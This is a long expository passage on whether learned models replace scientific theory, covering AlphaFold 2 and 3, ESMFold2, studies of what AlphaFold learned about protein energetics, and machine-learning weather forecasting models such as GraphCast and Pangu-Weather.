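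The program then feeds its results back into the network, a step called recycling, for four passes in all. To see how the prediction developed, Jumper and colleagues extracted a shape after every block, which gave 192 shapes per protein. For LmrP, a transport protein from bacteria, the network reached the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the pieces through nearly all the blocks. These shapes are stages of a calculation, and there is no reason to think a real chain passes through them as it folds.

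Finally, the network estimates its accuracy for each residue on a scale from 0 to 100. This confidence score, called pLDDT, predicts how well the distances between nearby residues will match the measured ones. Jumper and colleagues checked it on 10,795 protein chains whose structures became public after the training data cut-off. Chains with an average pLDDT of 90 had an actual accuracy score of about 89, although individual chains varied. The barometer rule and Google Flu Trends gave no such warning of where they would fail. But pLDDT is itself a learned prediction, so biologists have less reason to trust it for proteins unlike any that people have measured.

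The engineers trained the network on measured shapes released by April 2018. They also had an early version predict the unknown shapes of about 350,000 proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on these and the measured shapes. Training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores designed for neural networks. The finished network can predict the shape of a 256-residue protein in less than a minute on one graphics processor, not counting the database search.

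### Results at CASP14

AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin. The table gives the median error of its predictions and of the next best group's.

| | AlphaFold 2 (ångströms) | Next best (ångströms) |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone of the chain | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| All atoms | 1.5 | 3.5 |

AlphaFold 2's median GDT was 92.4 overall and 87 for proteins with no recognizable relative of known shape. Bouatta and colleagues give a backbone error below 1.6 ångströms for half the targets, where a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. That error is less favorable than the figures that leave out the 5 percent of residues that fit worst in each protein. Their poor fit sometimes reflects faults in the measurement and sometimes real mistakes in the prediction.

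The accuracy largely held up outside the contest. On 3,144 newer chains without a close relative in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. This test was harder in one respect, because it scored whole chains, whereas CASP had scored their compact parts separately.

AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five of the roughly 100 targets. Three of these were parts of larger complexes, in which a protein's shape can depend on its partners. Experimenters had measured the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance, which is usually done on proteins in solution. Most of the shapes AlphaFold 2 was trained on came from crystals. The two measurements may have been less accurate, or AlphaFold 2 may predict the shape a protein has in a crystal rather than in solution. Jumper and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply when the program had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

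### AlphaFold 3 and its rivals

In May 2024 Abramson, Adler and colleagues introduced AlphaFold 3 in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs. According to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a simpler module that works only on the pair entries replaced the Evoformer. Diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, replaced the structure module. *Review of AlphaFold 3* describes how the program starts with a cloud of atoms and moves them step by step toward a plausible arrangement. This works for any kind of molecule, whereas AlphaFold 2's triangles worked only for amino acids. The engineers also dropped the built-in treatment of rotation and instead trained the network on randomly rotated examples.

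By then AlphaFold was widely used. DeepMind and a European institute had put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free public database, over a thousand times as many as had been determined by experiment. In October 2024 Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins.

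In May 2026 the research institute Biohub released ESMFold2, which uses a protein language model. Biohub (2026) trained the language model to predict amino acids in about 2.8 billion sequences, so ESMFold2 can predict a protein's shape without first looking up related proteins. Even without that search, ESMFold2 beat AlphaFold 3 in Biohub's tests of how antibodies attach to their targets. However, *biological molecules as language* reports a comparison in which AlphaFold 3 scored higher, 82 percent to 79, even though ESMFold2 was given the related sequences. Biohub also used ESMFold2 to design small proteins to bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, between 36 and 88 percent of the designs bound, depending on the target. These results are stronger evidence than a good score on known proteins, because the designs were new.

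Biohub published 1.1 billion predicted structures along with the model, many from microbes in soil and seawater that biologists have barely studied. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) quotes several scientists who were impressed. But Martin Steinegger, whose team had found the original ESMFold weak on unusual proteins, wanted to know whether the new one did better. Nobody has measurements to check most of the predicted structures against.

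General-purpose AI models can now do some of this work too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) had such models write code to predict the structures of proteins from the 2024 contest without specialized neural networks. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had an average GDT of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures and 24.1 when it could not, so whatever it had learned about protein chemistry was of limited use without those databases. Using standard formulas for a protein's energy to choose the better of two predictions worked hardly better than guessing.

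The latest contest, CASP17, ended in Rome in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) of the Xinhua news agency report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the most promising result.

### What is still hard to predict

In late July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that some members had left the company and others had moved to different projects, many of them more than a year earlier. Jumper had announced in June that he was going to Anthropic. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised, since he had said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. He added that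 "a whole string" of problems is still not fully solved, including the shapes of proteins that change as they work and how other molecules bind to them.

The structures of proteins that change shape are hard to predict partly because of how researchers posed the problem. A channel in a cell membrane may have an open shape and a closed one, and both are correct. AlphaFold 2 learned from records that usually show a protein in one state, and CASP scored its predictions against one measured shape. AlphaFold 2 could therefore score very well by predicting a single shape, even for a protein that works by switching between two.

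Other proteins have no fixed shape. Soft Machines' *AI and the problems of protein folding* estimates that about 30 percent of the proteins in human cells are disordered and that another 20 percent have long disordered stretches. AlphaFold 2 usually gives these stretches low confidence scores, which are a useful warning but do not show how the stretches move or what they do. A correct final shape also does not show why some proteins misfold and clump together, as happens in Alzheimer's disease.

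### Is AlphaFold theory-free?

AlphaFold seems like the kind of science Chris Anderson predicted in 2008. Its engineers did not need to know how a protein chain folds, and their system beat every method based on calculating the forces. Anderson had praised J. Craig Venter for collecting DNA from unknown organisms in the ocean, and AlphaFold 2 relied on sequences gathered in a similar way. When Jumper and colleagues removed two databases rich in DNA from soil, seawater and other environments, AlphaFold 2's average GDT at CASP14 fell by 6.1 points.

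AlphaFold relies on a great deal of human knowledge. Experimenters took decades to measure the 175,000 or so structures in the public archive, the Protein Data Bank. They worked out most of them from the patterns that X-rays make when they pass through a crystal, which requires a theory of how X-rays scatter. Evolutionary theory gave researchers a reason to compare related proteins and to expect that residues in contact would change together. The triangle updates and the treatment of rotation came from geometry. Google DeepMind (2021) attributed parts of the design to intuitions about the physics and geometry of proteins.

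The engineers built much less knowledge of forces into AlphaFold 2. It places hydrogen bonds, weak attractions that help hold a protein together, without a formula for their strength. It uses standard force formulas only at the end, to correct impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms, and this step does not make the predictions more accurate. Researchers have since tested how much physics the network learned in training.

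Later systems needed less help from their designers. AlphaFold 3 works without the built-in treatment of rotation, and ESMFold2 can work without a table of related sequences because its language model has learned from billions of sequences. This fits Goldblum and colleagues' finding that general-purpose networks can often learn patterns that designers used to build in. Both systems still depend on the same measured structures and on a record of evolution for their knowledge.

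I think "theory-free" misdescribes how people built AlphaFold but is close to right about how it reaches an answer. Nobody derives the predicted shape from general claims about forces, the way Newton derived Kepler's rule, and the prediction doesn't include an explanation of why the chain takes that shape. Bouatta and colleagues compare AlphaFold to a powerful new experimental technique. Structures measured by experiment also come without an explanation. When the first measured structures appeared, Richard Feynman complained that "we do not understand why it works the way it does."

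## What AlphaFold has learned about the physics of proteins

AlphaFold's engineers gave it few formulas for the forces inside a protein, but it may have learned a substitute for them. Researchers disagree about how much of the physics it has learned. Some think it recognizes patterns, giving a new sequence a shape like those of similar sequences in its training data. Others think it has learned an approximate energy function, a rule that assigns an energy to every shape a chain could take. Proteins settle into low-energy shapes, so a good energy function is lowest at or near the shape that experimenters measure.

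Energy also determines how common each shape is. If a protein can take shapes A and B, with free energies $E_A$ and $E_B$, the shares of time it spends in them satisfy

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{(E_B - E_A)/RT}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $R$ a constant of nature. At room temperature $RT$ is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. An advantage of 1.4 kilocalories per mole, roughly what one hydrogen bond adds to a protein's stability, therefore makes A about ten times as common as B.

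The two readings lead to different expectations about new cases:

| Case | If AlphaFold has learned an energy function | If it recognizes patterns |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate shape, with no related sequences to consult | It can tell good candidates from bad | It has little to go on |
| A protein that switches between two shapes | It finds both and prefers the more stable one | It returns the more familiar one |
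| A drug whose binding site no longer has room for it | It moves the drug out | It leaves the drug in place |
| A drug that binds in an unfamiliar way | It does about as well as usual | It does worse |

### Ranking shapes that AlphaFold cannot find

AlphaFold 2 predicts badly when it has no related sequences. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, suggested that the network may need these sequences only to find the right region among an astronomical number of shapes, and may then use a learned energy function to find the structure within that region. If so, it should be able to judge a proposed shape without any related sequences.

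They tested this with decoys, which are candidate shapes of varying quality. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 a decoy in place of its usual template, the measured shape of a related protein, along with the protein's sequence and nothing else. They stripped the decoy of its own sequence and most of its side chains, because AlphaFold had been overconfident about decoys whose sequence matched the protein's. They then gave each decoy the score

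$$\text{pLDDT} \times \text{pTM} \times \text{TM}(\text{decoy},\ \text{output})$$

The first two factors are AlphaFold's confidence in the details and in the overall shape. The last measures how similar the decoy is to the shape AlphaFold produced, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it penalizes decoys that AlphaFold changed a great deal.

The test covered 133 proteins, with thousands of decoys each. The average rank correlation between the score and the decoys' true quality was 0.925, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A neural network designed for this task got 0.831, and the hand-designed energy function of Rosetta, an older prediction program, got 0.760. Without decoys or related sequences, AlphaFold's predictions for the same proteins had an average similarity of only 0.408 to the true shapes. So AlphaFold could recognize good shapes that it could not produce, which would be surprising if it had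 just memorized which shape goes with which sequence. It also outperformed every ranking method entered in the 2020 CASP contest, on proteins that were new to it.

Roney and Ovchinnikov then linked two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose shapes and the other to score them. By adjusting the proposals to raise the score, they substantially improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins. But the search sometimes got stuck on a bad shape.

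They use "energy" to mean a function whose best values are near the true structure and that broadly tracks how likely a protein is to take a given shape, not the free energy in the formula above. Their claim is weaker than the one in a summary by the American Physical Society (APS), which reported that AlphaFold predicts folding in a way that reflects the physical interactions between amino acids.

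Research on binding supports the same conclusion. The protein LC8 attaches to loose, disordered stretches of many other proteins. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold can predict which proteins bind to LC8, and that its scores correlate with how tightly they bind. The correlation was clear only within a uniform set of measurements, and mixed data looked random. The paper concludes that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, but one that probably resembles the natural function only near its minima. *Protein structure predictors implicitly define binding energy functions*, by Nori, Uhler and Jin, also argues that programs like AlphaFold 3 contain an energy function, although their confidence scores are too coarse to show small differences in energy.

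Side chains can rotate around their bonds, and by the formula above, low-energy angles should occur more often than high-energy ones. A program that has learned the energies should reproduce those preferences. In *An Evaluation of Biomolecular Energetics Learned by AlphaFold*, Lyu, Du and colleagues examined more than 3.4 million interactions in 3,939 structures. They found that AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 capture basic energetic principles but have widespread biases in how they arrange atoms, and that nearly a third of the interactions between side chains involve the wrong partner. Repeated runs of AlphaFold 3 also failed to reproduce the range of shapes seen in experiments. AlphaFold can make these errors and still score highly at CASP because the main CASP score depends on the path of the chain, not on where the side chains point.

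Wendler (2026) describes an experiment on ESMFold, the predecessor of ESMFold2. The researchers took internal values that the network had computed for a protein with a hairpin, where the chain doubles back on itself, and copied them into its calculation for a protein made of helices. In the first eight blocks of the network, copying the values for the sequence produced a hairpin in the second protein. In later blocks, copying the values for pairs of residues did so. The early blocks pass on chemical properties such as electric charge, and the later ones work out distances and contacts between residues. ESMFold therefore uses some chemistry, but a program that only recognized patterns could also use charge, since residues with opposite charges are often neighbors in known structures.

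### Folding paths and second shapes

AlphaFold and similar programs produce a series of partial shapes before their final prediction. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) asked whether these shapes resemble the stages of real folding. They collected 170 proteins whose folding had been studied in experiments. Of these, 90 fold in a single step and 80 go through an intermediate stage. The researchers modified seven programs to print their partial shapes, and DeepMind provided those of AlphaFold 2.

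The best of the seven programs, RoseTTAFold, distinguished the two kinds of protein with an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, while a classifier that used only chain length scored 0.74. AlphaFold 2 was right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for chain length, though Outeiral and colleagues had only one AlphaFold 2 run per protein. Chain length also predicted folding speed better than the programs did. For a smaller set of proteins, experiments had shown which parts fold first. Only EVfold predicted this better than chance, and its final structures were less accurate than those of its closest competitors. Even in the most realistic programs, including AlphaFold, 30 to 40 percent of the partial shapes had overlapping atoms.

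This is good evidence that nobody can infer a folding mechanism from the steps of AlphaFold's calculation. It is weaker evidence about whether AlphaFold has learned how a protein's energy depends on its structure, because a model that had learned this could find the lowest-energy structure without following the path the protein takes as it folds.

Proteins that switch between two folds provide a more direct test. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) examined 92 such proteins. Both folds of each were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. The researchers generated more than 280,000 predictions, using several versions of AlphaFold and two methods for making its output more varied, and counted a success if both folds of a protein appeared at least once. They succeeded for 32 of the 92. For seven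 proteins outside the training data, they generated about 280,000 more predictions and succeeded for one.

Selecting predictions by AlphaFold's confidence scores gave worse results. With the most successful method, 30 percent of all predictions matched neither of a protein's two known folds, but among the predictions with the highest confidence, nearly 70 percent matched neither. Chakravarty and colleagues also used Roney and Ovchinnikov's method to rank the two known folds of 76 of the proteins. It picked the more stable fold half the time, no better than chance.

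Their clearest example of memorization is RfaH, a bacterial protein. One end of it is a bundle of helices that refolds into sheets when the protein attaches to the machinery that copies DNA into RNA. This end also forms sheets when experimenters produce it by itself. Given only the sequence of this end and no related sequences, AlphaFold predicted helices in all 25 runs, probably because its training data included the structure of the whole protein, where this sequence forms helices. In another case, AlphaFold gave the human protein BCCIPα the shape of BCCIPβ, another human protein whose sequence is 80 percent identical but whose shape is quite different.

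Chakravarty and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold has learned little or nothing about protein thermodynamics. Many of these proteins switch folds because they bind to something, which AlphaFold 2 ordinarily does not take into account, but including the binding partners in the programs' input hardly helped. Better ways of varying the output may help more. A later method found the second fold of one of the seven new proteins, although a related protein with that fold was probably in the training data. Brenda Rubenstein of Brown University welcomed the study but told Chemistry World that she "wouldn't bet too staunchly against machine learning models in general".

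### Blocked pockets and unfamiliar drugs

AlphaFold 3 and its rivals also predict where a small molecule, or ligand, will attach to a protein. Most drugs are ligands. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered binding sites so that the ligand should no longer fit, and checked whether the programs moved it. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Eleven of its residues touch the ATP. The researchers replaced all eleven in three ways:

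- with glycine, which has no side chain, so that almost nothing holds the ATP in place
- with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket
- with residues as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity.

Four programs, including AlphaFold 3, mostly kept the ATP in or near the pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms. Three of the four did much the same with a drug bound to MEK1, a complex not in their training data. Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 on a standard set of 285 complexes. Whichever replacement they made, more than half of the ligands the model had placed correctly stayed where they were.

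The researchers estimated what would happen to the ATP by simulating the forces between atoms, without making the altered proteins. In the simulations, the ATP stayed bound 61 percent of the time in the original pocket, 42 percent with glycine and never with the other two replacements. Leaving the ATP in a blocked pocket was therefore a mistake, but leaving it in the glycine pocket was not clearly one.

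The programs' predictions changed more when the researchers altered the ligand. They attached methyl groups to glucose one at a time, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. In the simulations, glucose stayed bound 81 percent of the time with one methyl group, 6 percent with two and never with three or more. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the pocket as methyl groups were added. Another program, Chai-1, moved it out after the first methyl group, which was too soon. A third, Boltz-1, kept it close to its original position throughout.

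*AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs 2025) quotes Markus Lill as saying that the programs "only recognize patterns that they have seen before". The glucose results suggest this claim is a little too strong. Masters and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the failures with altered pockets, which is that changing eleven residues in a long chain hardly affects which related sequences and templates a program finds, so most of its input stays the same. The programs may be insensitive to mutations partly because their designers made them rely on a protein's relatives. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that predictions of protein shapes are also less sensitive to mutations than they should be.

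A program that recognizes patterns should do worse on unfamiliar cases. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four programs on 2,600 complexes published after the programs' training data ended. They measured each complex's familiarity by how closely a known complex matched its pocket and its ligand's shape, chemistry and position. The less familiar a complex was, the less often each program placed the ligand correctly.

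The researchers tested whether unfamiliar complexes are harder for any method by using a conventional docking program, which fits a ligand into a pocket with physics-based formulas. Given the correct shape of the protein, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. Copying the ligand's position from the most similar known complex worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 in very familiar cases. Two more years of training data did not seem to help a newer program, Boltz-2, with unfamiliar complexes.

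*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Mac1 is part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. The researchers had unpublished structures of Mac1 with 551 ligands, of which 489 were clear enough to use. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70 percent of these ligands within 2 ångströms of the right position, Boltz-2 placed 53 percent, and a docking program placed 40 percent. AlphaFold 3's errors had no meaningful relationship to how much a ligand resembled those in its training data.

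The two studies are compatible because they measure resemblance differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures. Škrinjar and colleagues had found that such comparisons miss chemically different ligands that sit in the same kind of pocket in the same way. Up to 326 of the Mac1 team's earlier molecules were public before the programs' training cutoff, and most of the new ones belonged to four chemical families. The training data therefore covered the pocket even when a new ligand was chemically unlike the ligands in that data.

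Two other results from the Mac1 study fit pattern recognition better than learned physics. In 20 of the complexes, a loop of the protein swings about 8 ångströms to open the pocket, and AlphaFold 3 never predicted this movement. Yet it often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. The researchers also took 2,340 molecules that earlier teams had tested against three other proteins, and checked how well AlphaFold 3's confidence separated binders from non-binders. Its AUC was between 0.46 and 0.61, compared with 0.71 to 0.79 for docking. The comparison somewhat favors docking, because the earlier teams had used docking to choose the molecules.

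### How far the two readings conflict

The readings partly overlap, because a network can learn an energy function from patterns. Rosetta's hand-designed energy function, which AlphaFold beat, also includes terms that its designers fitted to known structures. AlphaFold 2 must have learned more than a set of memorized shapes, since it can rank candidate structures for proteins whose shapes it cannot predict from the sequence alone. But it chooses between two real folds no better than chance, so it cannot have learned the true energies.

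A learned energy function can rank decoys well and still favor the wrong fold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protein's fold A has an energy 1.4 kilocalories per mole lower than fold B, so A is ten times as common. A network learns a function with a minimum at each fold, but it puts B 0.6 below A. For decoys near A, the function still gives better scores to those closer to A, so the ranking is nearly perfect. But the network will predict fold B, because of an error of only 2 kilocalories per mole. Ranking decoys requires only the rough location of a minimum, while choosing between two folds also requires the depth of each minimum. This fits the conclusion of the LC8 study that AlphaFold's energy function is realistic only near its minima.

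The amount of data also matters. Škrinjar and colleagues, who found some of the best evidence for memorization of ligands, accept that AlphaFold 2 learned an approximate energy landscape for protein shapes. They attribute this to the billions of protein sequences from which researchers can infer which residues touch. Ligands have no such evolutionary record, and AlphaFold 3 did better with the few kinds of ligand that appear in many known structures.

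The design of the networks may be part of the problem. *Boltz-1 as a force field* tests how well Boltz-1 can learn the energies of arrangements of atoms, which is what a force field calculates. Boltz-1 did badly, and the paper traces this to how the network represents the distances between atoms. Simple changes to that representation improved the results considerably. A network trained on structures might therefore learn more physics than AlphaFold has.

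The strong claims on each side conflict, because if AlphaFold had learned the physical interactions between amino acids in general, it should not leave ATP in a pocket that has no room for it. For biologists, AlphaFold is most reliable when predicting the usual shape of a natural protein with many known relatives. It is less reliable for alternative shapes, the effects of mutations and drugs that bind in new ways. These predictions still need checking with experiments or simulations, even when the confidence score is high.

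### Predicting folds and explaining folding

After DeepMind announced its 200 million predicted structures, some scientists objected that AlphaFold had sidestepped the protein folding problem instead of solving it, as Chemistry World's *The algorithm may have learnt about energy landscapes* recounts. They argued that the program had found associations between sequences and known structures and extended them to new proteins, without following the folding process.

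The objection matters in practice because some interventions depend on the folding process. As Outeiral and colleagues point out, biotechnologists who transfer a gene to another organism may find that the protein no longer folds properly, although its sequence and normal final shape are the same. They cannot work out what went wrong from a correct prediction of that shape. But many other questions in biology are about what a folded protein does, and for these the final shape is often the right place to start.

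Defenders of AlphaFold reply that researchers can use its predictions to find mechanisms. In 2024 Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna used it to look for sperm proteins that fit together. It predicted that TMEM81, a protein biologists knew little about, joins two others that sperm need for fertilization, and that the three form a site where a protein on the egg can attach. Showing that TMEM81 was necessary took an experiment, in which the researchers disabled its gene in zebrafish and mice and found that the males were infertile.

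The philosopher Annika Schuster defends a position between these two. She argues that AlphaFold 2 is too complex and opaque to contribute directly to an explanation of protein folding. But she thinks a method can also help people understand something by bringing information together, giving them new abilities and suggesting possible explanations. From a review of published research, she concludes that AlphaFold 2 has already done this for some questions in protein biology. Scientists first use the predictions to get a better grasp of their subject, then work out explanations themselves.

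Daria Zakharova, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that the principles AlphaFold uses count as scientific knowledge even though no person can state them, because scientific knowledge belongs to the community and these principles play the right role in its work. Her argument is easier to accept for knowledge than for understanding, which includes being able to reason about new cases. The work on TMEM81 gave biologists some of that ability, since they can now ask whether a man is infertile because his sperm lack the protein. But nobody has learned from AlphaFold how to work out why a new sequence folds as it does.

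## Weather forecasts from learned models instead of equations

Weather is a harder test than proteins for the claim that a predictor can replace a theory. AlphaFold had little competition from physics, because nobody could calculate the shape of a typical protein from the forces inside it. Meteorologists, however, have had a working theory for decades. Their equations for how air moves, warms and carries moisture come from established physics, and the resulting forecasts can predict where a hurricane will be several days ahead. Learned models now match or beat these forecasts on most measures.

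### Forecasting with equations

A physics-based forecast begins with an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, called an analysis. Instruments leave large gaps in coverage, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) takes a short forecast from a few hours earlier and adjusts it to fit new readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

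A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how each value will change over the next few minutes, again and again. For the eastward wind $u$, the main terms are

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} + f v$$

where $p$ is the pressure, $\rho$ the density of the air, $x$ the distance east, $v$ the northward wind and $f$ a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. Suppose the pressure falls by 4 hectopascals (hPa) over 400 kilometers toward the east. Air at rest will then gain about half a meter per second in ten minutes. As it speeds up, the rotation turns it, until it blows along the lines of equal pressure rather than across them.

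Many clouds and gusts are smaller than a grid cell, so programmers represent their average effect with approximate formulas, which are a leading source of error. ECMWF's most detailed single forecast, HRES, covers ten days on a grid with points roughly 10 kilometers apart and takes about an hour to compute. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states to estimate the forecast's uncertainty.

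### Forecasting with a network

GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, contains no equations of motion (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., *GraphCast*, 2022). It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. Each state has 227 values, such as temperature and wind at various heights, for each of about a million grid points. The network transfers these values to a mesh of 40,962 points that covers the globe, with short links between neighbors and long links between distant points. It updates every mesh point 16 times using the points linked to it, then converts the result into a change at each grid point. Repeating the whole step 40 times gives a ten-day forecast.

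The engineers adjusted the network's 36.7 million parameters to minimize its squared error on weather from 1979 to 2017. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips for neural networks, but a ten-day forecast takes less than a minute on one chip. On weather from 2018, GraphCast was more accurate than HRES for 90.3 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. HRES did better mostly in the stratosphere, far above the weather. HRES also uses a finer grid, so the two models' running times are not strictly comparable.

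Training on squared error favors forecasts that average the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 10 or 40 meters per second to a town, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 25, which is certain to be wrong. GraphCast's forecasts therefore become blurred at longer lead times. Lam and colleagues tested whether this explained its advantage over the equation-based model by blurring each model's forecasts by the amount that most reduced their error. GraphCast was still more accurate in 88 percent of the comparisons.

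Google DeepMind's GenCast avoids the problem by using diffusion, the technique in AlphaFold 3, to generate many forecasts, each a possible course of the weather. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) compared GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble and a newer Google model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on tropical cyclones from 2023 and 2024. Five days ahead, the average error in a storm's position was 370 kilometers for ECMWF's ensemble, 335 for GenCast and 230 for WeatherNext Cyclones. The ECMWF ensemble's error reached 230 kilometers at 3.75 days, so WeatherNext Cyclones gives about 30 hours more warning at that accuracy. It also runs eight times faster than GenCast.

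WeatherNext Cyclones also predicted wind speeds better than a specialized American physics-based model, although its input is too coarse to show a storm's core. Meteorologists had thought forecasting intensity required much finer detail. The coarse data evidently contain more information about intensity than meteorologists had recognized, and they now need to explain why.

Weather services use learned models alongside physics-based ones. Google has published forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones since June 2025, and a version ran operationally for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific that year. ECMWF has its own learned model, AIFS, which has been operational since 2025. In December 2026 it announced experimental AIFS forecasts up to six weeks ahead, as Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS*. Once trained, models of this kind run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, according to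 Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

### The theory inside the training data

GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather, rather than from raw measurements. ECMWF makes ERA5 by running a physics-based model through past decades and correcting it with observations in 12-hour windows. The values depend heavily on the physics-based model where there were few instruments, as over much of the ocean.

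*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) lists further ways learned models rely on physics-based ones. Learned models usually start from a physics-based analysis, and for forecasts several weeks ahead they often take physics-based forecasts as input. The paper concludes that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling".

A network can forecast the weather more accurately than the kind of physics-based model that produced its training data. A physics-based forecast runs for ten days without correction, while observations repeatedly pull a reanalysis back toward the real weather. A network that learns to get from one corrected state to the next can therefore learn to avoid some of the physics-based model's errors. But it also learns errors that the observations did not correct. The winds in tropical cyclones are too weak in the ERA5 reanalysis,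 and they are also too weak in the forecasts of many networks trained on it. WeatherNext Cyclones has less of this problem because it was also trained on records of nearly 5,000 observed storms.

Physics-based models also affect learned models' scores, because they help produce the data used as the truth. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles on temperatures in 2022. When they took ERA5 as the truth, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble. When they took ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, three of the four had errors 43 to 61 percent larger than those of ECMWF's ensemble two days ahead. The fourth, WeatherNext 2, still beat ECMWF's ensemble, but its engineers had trained it partly on that analysis. Some of a learned model's measured accuracy is therefore agreement with one particular reconstruction of the weather.

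Learned models have replaced the equations in the step from today's weather to tomorrow's. This supports the claim that a predictor can be more accurate than the best available theory-based model, but it does not show that anyone could have built these predictors without the theory, which was used to produce the complete states of the atmosphere they learned from. ECMWF is now testing a more independent system, AI-DOP, which learns to forecast directly from observations and began moving to real-time use in November 2026. ECMWF is also still investing in reconstructions of past weather, and the first data from ERA5's successor are due toward the end of 2027, according to its *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

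### Disturbing an average atmosphere

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) asked whether Pangu-Weather, a learned model from the Chinese company Huawei, had learned the dynamics of the atmosphere or only which patterns tend to follow which. They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than the atmosphere on any real day, and kept it steady by subtracting the change that the model predicted for it. They then added one local disturbance. Nothing in the training prevented the disturbance from affecting the whole globe at once, and they expected it to do so.

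Instead, the disturbances spread at realistic speeds. In one experiment, Hakim and Masanam created an area of low pressure several kilometers up without adding matching winds. After an hour, air was flowing toward the low at about 5 meters per second. After three hours the wind had reached 10 meters per second and turned clockwise, and after six it blew nearly along the lines of equal pressure, as the equation above implies.

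In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed areas of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hPa deep did not strengthen, while deeper ones grew into hurricanes and took a familiar path to the northwest. When they removed all the water vapor, a storm that had grown with the vapor present died out. Real hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water vapor. The network's training data included no dry atmospheres, so this is some evidence that it can predict the effects of interventions. But they compared the results with textbook descriptions, not with the same experiments in a physics-based model, and they claimed only qualitative agreement.

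### Tiny errors that grow too slowly

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that very small errors in a forecast's starting state grow faster than larger ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, an error's last doubling to a given size might take one day, the doubling before it half a day, the one before that a quarter of a day, and so on. These times never add up to more than two days, however small the starting error, so better instruments could not extend the forecast beyond that. If every doubling took a day, halving the starting error ten times, to about a thousandth of its size, would extend the forecast by ten days.

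Physics-based models reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, often called the butterfly effect. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather does not, because its smallest errors grow no faster than the rest. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar failure in four recent models that produce ensembles, although their errors spread correctly from small scales to large ones.

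In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of a butterfly effect in learned weather models to training data that leave out the small, fast motions where errors grow most quickly. Pangu-Weather has four networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network came closer to showing one, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

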